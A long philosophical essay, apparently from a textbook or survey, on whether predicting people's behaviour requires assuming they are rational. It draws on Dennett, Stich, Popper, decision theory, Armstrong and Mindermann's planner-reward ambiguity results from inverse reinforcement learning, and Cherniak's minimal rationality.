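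### The boy at the lemonade stand

Dennett thinks that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person didn't know or a goal we had misjudged, and only later question his rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich says that this is just wrong. If a neighbour's boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich first thinks that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Most of us would also blame faulty reasoning when someone fails Wason's task.

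In ordinary explanations, we also distinguish between kinds of mistake. Stich imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he made a slip working out the setting by hand, or perhaps he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Neither explanation makes sense for an ideally rational agent. Which one we accept affects how much we blame the astronaut and what we predict, since a working computer would prevent the slip and a reminder would prevent the oversight.

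Stich finds two responses in Dennett's writings, sometimes in the same paper, and calls them the hard line and the soft line.

On the hard line, Dennett keeps the ideal of rationality and holds that intentional description does not cover lapses from it. He writes that when a man sincerely contradicts himself there is "no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". To predict a lapse, we must use the design stance or the physical stance. Dennett admits that a chess player may say that her opponent will forget about her knight once she moves her queen. But he regards this as a loose generalization from experience, which would become a prediction from the design or physical stance if anyone made it rigorous.

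Stich replies that "intentional description" is ambiguous. If it means describing someone as an ideally rational agent, it can't include a lapse. But if it means ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. The hard line would also make the psychology of reasoning incoherent, because the field describes its findings in terms of what people believe and infer.

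The same problem arises for desires. One of Stich's characters, Smith, knows that a taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he stares at a bar by the checkout, buys it and eats it. Another, Brown, collects spiders and hates hot weather, but arranges to spend his holiday hunting a desert species in Nevada. It is hard to see why Brown ought to want that spider, so on the hard line he doesn't. Yet anyone who knows that he does want it can predict where he will go.

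The hard line is partly right, since the chess player has to learn from experience that her opponent forgets knights. But she still needs his beliefs and desires to predict how he will act on a mistake, so she can't give up the intentional stance as soon as he makes one. Once he has forgotten the knight, he will think his rook is safe and leave it where it is, because he wants to win and sees a better use for his move.

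The soft line avoids this problem. It replaces the single ideal with a family of imperfect intentional systems, each with specified defects of memory or reasoning, and uses experiments to find which one best predicts a given person or species. This would turn Dennett's policy of revising downward into a research programme. He had doubts about fixing a permitted amount of error, but in a later paper he grants that people learn a great deal about one another's habits from experience. He insists only that they add this knowledge to a framework of what an agent ought to believe and want.

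Stich much prefers the soft line, but he thinks his own approach, which compares the person with ourselves, is better still, for two reasons. The first is that Dennett treats beliefs as useful fictions for predicting what someone will do, which need not correspond to anything in the head. Stich doubts that such fictions could support moral responsibility. He argues that if we discovered that some people were puppets controlled by Martians, we would stop counting them as believers and moral agents, even if their behaviour were as predictable as before.

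His other reason bears more directly on prediction. He thinks we mostly have no idea what an agent should believe or want. Should Descartes have believed his theory of vortices? Should a frog believe that there is an insect to its right, or just that there is food there, or just that something tasty will land in its mouth if it flicks its tongue? If these questions have no answers, we have no ideal to start from and then adjust for the agent's limits and errors.

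This is a serious objection to a general theory of rational belief, but a predictor often doesn't need one. At the lemonade stand, arithmetic determines the right change, so she knows the correct answer and how far off the boy is likely to be. She has no such standard for Descartes, and could not have used any version of the stance to predict which theory he would invent.

### The argument from evolution

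Dennett's appeal to evolution could rescue the hard line by showing that irrationality is rare. Stich reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Natural selection favours ways of inferring that generally produce true beliefs, because true beliefs help an animal cope with its surroundings.
2. A way of inferring that generally produces true beliefs is rational.
3. So natural selection favours rational ways of inferring, and evolved creatures such as people will have them.

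Stich's objection to the first step is that useful beliefs can be false, and he supports it with John Garcia's experiments on rats. Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. The rats strongly avoided that flavour after a single episode, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats behaved as if they believed that the food had made them ill, which was always false in the laboratory. Stich suspects that it is usually false in the wild too, because most illnesses probably don't come from distinctively flavoured food. His argument needs this only to be possible, and nothing about natural selection rules it out.

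Stich argues against the second step with the example of a toad that learns in one trial not to eat a noxious millipede, but will swallow metal pellets rolled past it until it is too heavy to jump. The toad's way of choosing food generally works where it evolved, but is hard to call rational when it leads the toad to swallow pellets. Stich thinks that many human errors arise in the same way, when people take a method that works on familiar problems and apply it to problems their ancestors never met. One could avoid this objection by defining "rational" as whatever evolution favours, but then a predictor could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what to expect.

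McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, separate false beliefs caused by a breakdown in the way a person forms beliefs from those that arise when everything is working normally. They give the example of a computer that solves physics problems using Newton's laws. It has broken down if a glitch makes it give the wrong answer about a falling apple, but it may be running exactly as its designer intended if it gives the wrong answer about an apple moving at nearly the speed of light. In people, a breakdown makes some patients take their own reflection for a stranger who is following them, whereas a straight stick in water looks bent even to healthy people whose eyes are working normally.

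McKay and Dennett then ask whether evolution has ever favoured a false belief because the belief itself was useful. They exclude cases where an animal acts cautiously without believing anything false, and cases where the false belief is only a by-product of something useful. They accept only positive illusions as candidates, such as people's tendency to overrate themselves and their prospects.

This weakens Garcia's rats as evidence, since a rat can avoid a flavour without believing that it is poisonous. Stich had anticipated the point and replied that selection could shape beliefs in the same way as aversions. Even if few false beliefs are adaptive, people may still have many. The Newtonian computer gives wrong answers whenever someone uses it outside its range, and on Stich's account people do the same. Evolution gives some reason to expect sensible behaviour in the situations a species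 evolved to deal with, but much less reason to expect it in Wason's experiments.

### Competence and performance

L. Jonathan Cohen's *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (2012, first published in 1981) defends human rationality in a different way, by comparing reasoning with speaking a language. People often utter ungrammatical sentences because they are tired or forget how the sentence began, but linguists still take them to know the grammar of their language. Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, the rules she has mastered, from her performance, what she says. According to Cohen, experiments on reasoning can reveal only faults of performance.

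He argues that philosophers can only work out the standards of good reasoning from people's intuitions about particular inferences, by looking for the simplest set of principles that fits most of them. A psychologist describing people's competence would use the same intuitions and the same method, and so arrive at the same principles. If people's competence were different, their intuitions would be different, and so would the standards, so their competence can't fall short of the standards.

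Stich replies that, just as French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, people may well have different competences in reasoning. Cohen would then have to say whose competence sets the standard. If each person's own competence does, even a stupid inference is correct for anyone whose competence allows it. If the majority's does, it would be good reasoning to ignore regression to the mean, as most people do (regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one). Stich thinks that people defer to experts instead, and will accept that an inference is bad even when nearly everyone finds it natural.

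The experiments give Cohen some support. The students who fail the task with letters and numbers presumably have much the same abilities as those who solve it with envelopes. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, notes that people are poor at producing logical conclusions but rather good at recognizing sound ones, and suggests that they often start from an incomplete picture of the problem. That would also explain why people do better on the Linda problem when they talk to two others.

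But inattention doesn't seem to explain the mistakes of some of Wason and Johnson-Laird's subjects, who didn't recognize the right answer even when they saw it. In a version with half-covered cards, subjects had to test whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Some said that they needed to uncover only the card with a visible circle on the left. The experimenters then had them uncover that card and the one with no circle on the right, which turned out to have a circle on the left. Many agreed that the second card made the rule false, but still insisted that they had needed to uncover only the first.

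The distinction matters less to a predictor than to Cohen, because she wants to know which cards people will choose. If people have perfect competence but regularly fail to apply it to the task, they will make the same choices as people whose competence is faulty. Cohen's view may help her guess when people will improve, for example with more time or a hint, but it gives her no reason to expect ideal answers.

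### Whether the experimenters use the wrong standard

Another defence is that the participants reason well by a standard that the experimenters have overlooked. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued this about the Linda problem, saying that people don't understand "probability" and "and" as the experimenters do. In everyday English, "bank tellers and feminists" can mean the bank tellers together with the feminists, which is a larger group than the bank tellers alone.

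Hertwig and Kahneman tested this jointly in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, by comparing "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists". The second wording is hard to read as adding the groups together. Their three experiments gave conflicting results, but in the larger replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the change in wording made no difference. The replication also answers the objection that one woman's job has no correct probability because probability applies only to repeated events. Even if that is true, there is certainly a correct rule for counting 100 women.

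Several researchers have proposed that people doing the selection task choose the most informative evidence instead of testing the rule by strict logic. Suppose a doctor suspects that everyone who eats a rare berry gets a rare rash. A person who ate the berry and has no rash would refute this. But hardly anyone without the rash will have eaten the berry, so the doctor sensibly questions people who have the rash. Choosing the even number could be a similar strategy.

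The comparison is imperfect, because the people in Wason's task have only four cards to consider. In *Bayesians too should follow Wason*, Crupi (2024) gives a general analysis that includes the rival standards as special cases, and concludes that none of them justifies the usual answers.

Even a successful defence of this kind would cover only the task it was designed for. In another experiment that Stich describes, subjects tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones while the experimenters gave them made-up scores. The experimenters then told them the scores were false and showed them the sheet that had assigned them in advance to success, average performance or failure. Subjects in the success group still rated their own ability much higher than the average group rated theirs, and subjects in the failure group rated theirs lower. No unusual reading of "and" or "if" explains why they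 kept these beliefs about their ability after losing all the evidence for them.

### What it takes to find an error

To score a student's choice of cards as a mistake, an experimenter has to interpret him. She must assume that he read the rule, understands "if", wants to give the right answer and is pointing at the cards he has decided on. If he were irrational in all these respects, his pointing wouldn't be an answer, right or wrong.

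The experimenter can check some of these assumptions. When the subjects with the half-covered cards saw a circle on the left and none on the right, they said that the rule was false, so they understood what would break it. Their original choice of cards therefore counts as an error and not as a misunderstanding. The experiments can show that someone who understands a rule may still not see how to test it, which is enough to refute ideal rationality. They can't show that people are completely irrational or have no beliefs, because the evidence that the subjects reasoned badly about which cards to uncover depends on evidence that they reasoned well about what they found.

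Dennett came to accept as much. In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, his longer reply to Stich, he uses "rational" as a general term of approval for good thinking, without tying it to any formal theory. He says it does not mean perfect consistency or deductive closure, although *Intentional Systems* had required closure. He also returns to the lemonade stand, where we expect the boy to be surprised when we point out his mistake, so we must think he believed he had given the right change. But it is hard to say exactly what else the boy believed about the coins and the price, and Dennett takes this to show that ascriptions of belief become unclear around an error. Stich can agree, but the customer can still predict that the boy will apologize and hand over two cents.

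The charge therefore holds against ideal rationality, and a predictor who assumed ideal rationality would be wrong about nearly everyone who attempts Wason's task. The charge is much weaker against a more modest condition, for example that people usually draw the easy conclusions that matter to what they are doing. In the typical results for letters and numbers, at least nine people in ten choose the vowel, which takes one obvious step from the rule. Most of them miss the odd number, which the rule doesn't mention.

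## Whether the assumption is empty

The experimenters could score a choice of cards as a mistake because they had already decided what the participant believed and wanted. If they leave that open, a defender of his rationality can say that he turned over the vowel and the even number because he thought he had to point to the cards the rule mentions, or because he wanted to get home. With the right belief or goal added, his choice becomes the best one he could have made. If such a belief or goal is always available, the claim that people are rational excludes no behaviour, and nobody can use it to predict anything.

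The charge that the assumption is empty conflicts with the charge that it is false, because a claim that excludes nothing can't be false. But people easily shift from a strong version that is false to a weak one that is empty, and the philosopher Karl Popper described a single principle as both false and almost empty.

### Popper's rationality principle

In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), Popper compares explanations of social events with explanations of eclipses. A lamp for the sun and two wooden balls for the earth and moon can show why eclipses keep happening, but the model also needs laws of motion to make the balls move. A model of a social situation contains people's aims and what they know about how to achieve them. In place of laws of motion, Popper assumes only that people act appropriately to their situation. He calls this principle "almost empty" because everything specific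 about the people is already in the model.

Popper also calls the rationality principle false. His counterexample is a flustered driver who desperately tries to park where there is no space. But when a theory built on the principle fails, he advises blaming the model. We already know that people sometimes act inappropriately, so we learn little from rediscovering this, while we may learn something new by correcting the model. He thinks the principle is usually close enough to the truth that when a theory fails drastically, the main cause must be something else. Without the principle, theorists could explain every event by inventing a different kind of foolishness. Since most rival theories share the principle, a test between them doesn't count against it.

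Popper applies the principle broadly. On his account, generals who lose battles act adequately for the situation as they see it, a madman's acts suit his obsessions, and a pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car and hits a cyclist acts sensibly given what he saw. Popper denies that the principle has become a tautology, because a tautology is true and the principle, he says, is false. This reply works only if there are some acts, like the driver's, that the principle can't cover.

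Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, defends Popper by contrasting the driver with the pedestrian. The pedestrian didn't see the cyclist, but the driver can see that his car won't fit, so his behaviour is inappropriate even to the situation as he sees it. Lagueux admits that the line between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour is much harder to draw than Popper supposes. Perhaps the driver needs to let off steam. If we add that to his aims, his manoeuvres are appropriate after all, and he is no longer a counterexample to the principle.

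Popper's policy suits historians better than forecasters, and he thinks the theoretical social sciences can hardly ever predict single events anyway. He counts a person's skill as part of the situation, so the boy at Stich's lemonade stand acts appropriately for someone who is bad at sums. This is harmless if the customer includes his poor arithmetic in her model before she buys another glass. If she instead brings it up only when the change is wrong, she can explain whatever change he gives but can't predict it.

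### Definitions that leave nothing out

The assumption can also become empty through the definition of "rational". Stich finds hints in Dennett's work that a rational way of reasoning is one that natural selection favours. On that definition, even a toad that swallows metal pellets counts as rational, and it is "tautologous" that evolved creatures believe, want and do what they ought, except when they malfunction.

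Stich points out that to apply this definition to toads, a predictor would have to study their bodies, surroundings and history, which is the work the intentional stance is meant to spare her. Someone who already knows how toads choose food gains nothing by adding that their method is rational.

The assumption seems less empty in decision theory, which sets definite conditions on preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea can't be maximizing expected utility, since the utility of tea would have to be higher than itself. These preferences could fit the theory only if a theorist redescribed the outcomes, for example by treating "water when the alternative is tea" and "water when the alternative is coffee" as different outcomes.

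It is less clear what the theory implies about beliefs. The earlier result that the same preferences fit both coherent and incoherent degrees of belief comes from Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2022, first published in 2000). It holds unless we simply assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

Squaring every probability is an easy way to construct incoherent degrees of belief that fit someone's choices. Irene Adler gave the photograph a 70 per cent chance of surviving if she left it, and a 30 per cent chance of burning. Suppose we say instead that her degrees of belief are 0.49 and 0.09, which break the laws of probability because they don't add up to 1, and that she weights each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief. Leaving the photograph is still worth √0.49 × 100 = 70, and every other option keeps its value too. We therefore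 can't tell from her choices whether she has coherent beliefs and the standard rule of choice, or incoherent beliefs and a rule that compensates for them.

Perhaps the two descriptions don't really differ. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines whether such alternatives are different psychological models or only different notations. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, it is natural to think that measuring belief from 0 to 1 rather than 0 to 100 is a convention. Squared probabilities may likewise be an unusual scale for the same beliefs. If so, the incoherent description is the coherent one in a different notation. If not, Adler's choices can't show that her beliefs are coherent. A forecaster can use either description in both cases, because the two lead to the same predictions. Zynda's result is a problem for someone who wants to know whether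 an agent's beliefs really are rational.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann turn the charge that the rationality assumption is empty into theorems about the pairs of planner *p* and reward function *R* that produce a given policy, *p*(*R*) = *π*. They imagine an observer who knows how the environment works and what the agent does in every possible situation. She has nothing left to predict and only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

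Their first theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. So even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. The regret of a policy is the gap between the most reward anyone could have obtained and the reward the policy obtains:

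Reg(*π*, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*^π(*R*),

where *V*\* is the expected total reward under the best policy and *V*^π the expected total under *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that she can't exclude gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

They also construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit every policy but tell us nothing about the agent:

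- **The planner ignores reward.** The planner always produces *π*, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- **The planner maximizes a reward for doing what the policy does.** The reward function, *R*_π, gives 1 for the act that *π* prescribes and 0 for any other. A greedy planner, which picks the act with the highest immediate reward, therefore follows *π*. The agent wants to do exactly what it does and is perfectly good at it.
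- **The planner minimizes the negated reward.** The reward is now −1 for the act that *π* prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward. The agent hates everything it does and is as bad as possible at avoiding it.

In its purest form, the charge of emptiness is that the rationality assumption fits any agent. Once we know how an agent behaves, we can describe it as wanting to do whatever it does, which makes it ideally rational.

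### A robot that turns left

Suppose a robot comes to a series of forks in a maze. At each fork there is a charger at the left-hand end and nothing at the right-hand end, and the robot always turns left. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Planner | Reward | Charger on the left | Ends swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the act with the highest reward | 1 for reaching the charger | Left | Right |
| Picks the act with the highest reward | 1 for turning left | Left | Left |
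| Always turns left, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Left | Left |

The three pairs make the same prediction until somebody swaps the ends. If the robot then turns right, only the charger-seeking pair fits its behavior. If it turns left, that pair is ruled out, but we still can't tell whether the robot likes turning left or does it out of habit.

We can also reverse the signs in any row. A robot that has a negative reward for turning left, and always picks the act with the lowest reward, will turn left. A robot that has a negative reward for reaching the charger, and chooses in the same way, will drive to the charger wherever we put it. Swapping the ends cannot distinguish a pair from its reversed version, because the two produce the same act in every situation.

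Suppose the robot does turn right after the swap. Someone can still claim that it is rewarded for its movements by writing a new reward: 1 for turning left when the charger is on the left, and 1 for turning right when the charger is on the right. This reward fits everything so far, but it was written too late to predict the turn, and it doesn't predict what the robot will do at a fork with two chargers. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer avoids this problem because she knows in advance what the robot does at every possible fork and can write a reward that covers them all. A real predictor has seen only some of the forks, so the choice of pair affects what she expects at the next one.

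### Why Occam's razor does not help

A reward for doing whatever one does looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer simple theories to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the observer could choose the simplest pair. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.

A degenerate pair can be almost as simple as "wants the charger", because it doesn't need to list what the robot does at every fork. Any pair that fits already contains the policy, since we can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. With a few extra lines of code, we can label that policy a habit, or write a reward that checks whether an act matches it. The program for the habit can include the whole charger-seeking program.

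So if *K* is complexity, and (*p*, *R*) is any pair that fits the policy, then

*K*(habit planner, zero reward) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is the small cost of the extra lines. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. The true pair can be simpler than a degenerate one by at most *c*, so a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to choose it.

For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann think the true pair does worse than this. A reasonable description of a person has to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people offer, but a reasonable pair must also specify how far each price departs from what the person really wants.

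Observers don't agree on such questions. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Since knowing the policy doesn't settle these questions, a pair that settles them needs a longer program. This part of the case is a conjecture with informal support. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair would probably solve the whole problem.

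The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we define the planner −*p* so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*, so the pair (−*p*, −*R*) fits whenever (*p*, *R*) does. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs, so even if the true pair were very simple, a preference for simplicity wouldn't distinguish what the agent wants from the exact opposite.

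Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the habit pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, favours the degenerate pairs, since each of them has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex doesn't help either, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, because a pair could use habit in some situations and greed in others until its parts balanced. The theorems assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true pair, but they would already have to know the true pair.

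This limits the earlier argument that ordinary scientific standards can replace a rationality assumption. Those standards helped Quine's linguist choose between "or" and "and" because the two translations led her to expect different answers from the speakers, but they can't help her choose between descriptions that lead her to expect the same behaviour in every case.

### Fixing the ascription in advance

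Dennett raises the emptiness charge against his own view, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. He rejects this attribution because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

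Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, whose predictions come true by luck or because they are so vague that almost anything would confirm them. In an example of a good prediction, an observer hears Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The observer predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. This prediction is specific enough to fail in many ways. The car might not come, or the husband might come alone or without the wine.

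This is a good answer for a forecaster, and it fits what happened in the maze. Anyone who said beforehand that the robot wanted the charger made a prediction that could have failed when the ends were swapped. But the answer assumes that the planner stays the same from one case to the next, and that the predictor knows it well enough to work out the next act. Mrs Gardner, for example, assumes that the husband will remember the wine and manage to buy it. If she may revise the planner after every failure, her assumption is as empty as it was for the lectern.

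However, fixing an ascription in advance can't decide between pairs with the same policy. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may be equally good, but he thinks that radically different ones hardly matter in practice for systems as complex as human beings, because complexity narrows the possibilities. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about temperature. If we give the thermostat eyes, ears and some knowledge of geography, and let it buy its own fuel, its control mechanism will suit hardly any other job.

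The argument restricts what an agent's beliefs can be about, but it doesn't exclude the pair with reversed signs, because the robot that hates chargers has beliefs about the same charger as the robot that wants one. A richer agent doesn't reduce the number of rewards that fit either, since Armstrong and Mindermann's construction works for any policy. This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the robot, but an engineer who wants to help it needs to know whether to supply more chargers or take them away.

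Their case of a manipulative advertisement raises the same question about people. A man sees it and buys the product. We can say that he acts rationally on a desire the advertisement gave him, or that his desires are unchanged and the advertisement overrode his judgement. If both descriptions fit what he does with and without the advertisement, we cannot tell from any record of his purchases which is correct.

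### Watching the agent in several environments

Another reply is that observers can learn more by watching an agent in different environments. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two sources of ambiguity about a reward function. One is only a matter of scale, since adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which acts are best. The other arises because the agent has faced too few environments. An observer can remove it by watching optimal behaviour in a class of environments that includes every possible way acts could lead to outcomes.

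*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an exact account of what remains unknown when there is only one environment, drawing on Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021). It assumes a "soft-optimal" agent, which chooses better acts more often but not always. Two reward functions then lead to the same policy when they differ only by a term of the form

Φ(*s*) − *γ* E[Φ(*s*′)],

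where *s* is the present situation, *s*′ is the next one, Φ is any bounded function that assigns a number to each situation, E is the average over what might happen next, and *γ* is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later.

The formula describes penalties that later rewards cancel. Suppose a robot doesn't care which way it turns at a fork. We then give it a penalty of 9 for turning left and a reward of 10 in the left-hand room, one step later. If *γ* is 0.9, the reward is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the fork, which cancels the penalty. The robot still has no reason to prefer either side, so we could never discover the penalty or the reward by watching it in this maze.

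Suppose we cross the corridors, so that turning left leads to the right-hand room. A robot with the charge and the payment loses 9 by turning left and gains the equivalent of 9 by turning right, so it will favour turning right. A robot with neither will still be indifferent. The two robots now behave differently, although no amount of data from the original maze could have distinguished them.

The observer could also rule out the hidden charge by assuming that rewards depend only on where the agent is, not on what it does. In some environments, depending on how acts lead from one situation to another, this assumption determines the reward function up to a constant.

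These results need a known planner. Amin and Singh assume the agent is optimal in every environment, and the lecture note's theorem assumes it is soft-optimal. If the planner is unknown, a robot that hates the charger and always picks the worst action by its own standards will behave exactly like the charger-seeking robot in every maze we can build. The planner must also stay the same across environments. If a person is alert in one setting and exhausted in another, an observer who assumes she chooses equally well in both may mistake her tiredness for a change in what she wants.

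### Adding assumptions about the agent

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes this dependence explicit. The observer first chooses a "behavioural model" *f*, which is another name for a planner. If the true reward function is *R*\*, she sees the policy *f*(*R*\*), and every reward function *R* with *f*(*R*) = *f*(*R*\*) fits what she sees. The set of reward functions she can't rule out therefore depends on the model she chose.

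Some of the remaining ambiguity about the agent's reward function may be harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who just wants to compute the best policy needs only a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. But the ambiguity is harmless only if the agent chooses as the model assumes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, because she can't derive these from observation alone. The theorems also apply to human observers, who often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

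Dennett's list of basic desires is an assumption of this kind. If we assume that a creature wants food and wants to avoid pain, we can't say that it hates food and finds it through bad planning. This assumption about the reward function lets us learn something about the planner. If a hungry animal repeatedly walks away from food it can see, we can conclude that it plans badly, unless it has some other desire or a false belief. Without any assumption about what the animal wants, we could always say that it wanted to walk away.

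It may also help to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She will win unless Bob has the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, and both fit her decision to call.

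If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. We could then distinguish two pairs that produce the same act, provided that the variable names are accurate. With a human Alice, we would probably watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she knows she will win, most of us would conclude that she wants the money, but we would be assuming that she isn't trying to lose and failing because she plays badly.

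## Minimal rationality: enough inference to be predictable

Cherniak argues by elimination that people predicting one another from beliefs and desires already use a rationality condition that is weak enough for real agents to meet but strong enough to rule some things out.

The weakest candidate comes from the assent theory of belief, on which an agent believes exactly the statements it would affirm. The agent doesn't have to draw conclusions from these statements, avoid contradicting itself, or act on them except by saying yes or no. Suppose a driver would affirm that there is a pedestrian ahead and that hitting her would be terrible. The assent theory lets us predict his answers if we ask him, but not that he will brake. Cherniak remarks that he often bets his life on a driver braking when he steps into a crosswalk.

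The strongest version of the rationality assumption is that the agent does everything "apparently appropriate", meaning whatever would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Such an agent would never be forgetful or careless, and it would work out every conclusion that bears on what to do. No finite creature could do this, even with the resources of a whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe. If having beliefs required this, people would have none, and we would have to predict their behavior from their neurons.

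People do predict each other from beliefs and desires, so Cherniak concludes that the condition they use must be stronger than the first and weaker than the second.

### Some but not all

He calls the result minimal rationality and divides it into three conditions. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires:

- **Action:** attempts some, but not necessarily all, of the acts that are apparently appropriate.
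- **Inference:** makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate, which here means useful for choosing what to do.
- **Consistency:** removes some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs.

The other two conditions follow from the first, because an agent that never made a useful inference would rarely find an appropriate act. Cherniak imagines someone who believes "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining". She also believes that she is below the dam and would drown if it broke, and she doesn't want to die. If she can't conclude that the dam will break, she might still leave on a whim, but not because of what she believes. If none of her beliefs affected what she inferred or did, we could predict nothing from them, and Cherniak would say she has no beliefs.

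The inference condition can't require an agent to make every inference that would be useful to it. Many mathematicians wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic and never found out, but nobody denies that they accepted the axioms.

Economists sometimes defend ideal rationality by comparing it to the ideal gas laws, which are strictly false but close enough to be useful. Cherniak thinks the comparison fails when identifying the best act requires solving a problem as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, because people then do no better than chance. Theorists tend not to notice such failures because they can't identify the best act either.

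The consistency condition needs similar limits. If an agent tolerated every contradiction, for any belief we used to predict its actions, it might also hold the opposite belief and act on that instead. But no agent can remove every contradiction. To check *n* independent propositions for consistency with a truth table, a computer must check 2^*n* lines. In a 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. In twenty billion years, it could not finish the table for 138 propositions.

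Because these conditions require only "some" of what is appropriate, a random agent could satisfy them all by luck. Suppose an agent picks at random from ten acts, only one of which suits the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it. Over 50 occasions, the chance that it does the suitable thing at least once is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99 per cent. The same would be true for almost any other beliefs and desires we ascribed to it. Cherniak therefore also requires "negative rationality", which means that the agent must avoid enough of the acts that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. The random agent fails this requirement because it does something unsuitable nine times out of ten.

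The argument is stronger against requiring ideal rationality than against requiring no rationality at all. A creature that reasoned only by consistent fallacies, like Datteri's system that infers rain from a wet floor, would fail the inference condition but still be predictable. Prediction requires only some reliable link between beliefs and actions, though in people much of that link consists of sound and useful inferences.

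The argument also allows for a very wide range of agents. An agent that makes 1% of the useful inferences and one that makes 99% both make some but not all of them. To make a specific prediction, we need to know which inferences an agent will make.

### Feasible inferences

Cherniak says that people already have a rough theory that ranks inferences by how hard they are for human beings. An inference is feasible if the agent has enough memory and time to make it, and the predictor expects the agent to make easier feasible inferences more often than harder ones. Such a ranking could distinguish Otto from Oscar, Stich's two factory workers, without comparing either to ourselves.

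Logical form is only a partial guide to difficulty. Cherniak expects people to get from "if *p* then *q*" to "if not *q*, then not *p*" much more easily than they get from "there is something such that, if it is F, everything is G" to "if everything is F, everything is G". But the second inference seems easy when it is about a football team. If there is one player whose injury would cost every player her bonus, then they will all lose their bonuses if they are all injured. Wason's task became easier in the same way when envelopes replaced the cards. The predictor therefore has to rank inferences by how difficult they are in the terms the agent meets them in, whether familiar or unfamiliar.

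The number of steps can also mislead. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* describes a puzzle that Toplak and Stanovich used in a 2002 survey. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person?

In the survey, 86 per cent of people answered that the information wasn't enough to tell, but the answer is yes. If Kate is married, then Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If she is unmarried, then she is the unmarried person, and she is looking at George, who is married. Each half of the argument is about as easy as an inference can be. A predictor who assumed deductive closure would still be wrong about at least 86 per cent of people, and so would one who assumed that people make any inference consisting of a few easy steps. Psychologists have to discover by experiment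 how inferences rank in difficulty, because logic alone doesn't determine the ranking.

### What the agent has in mind

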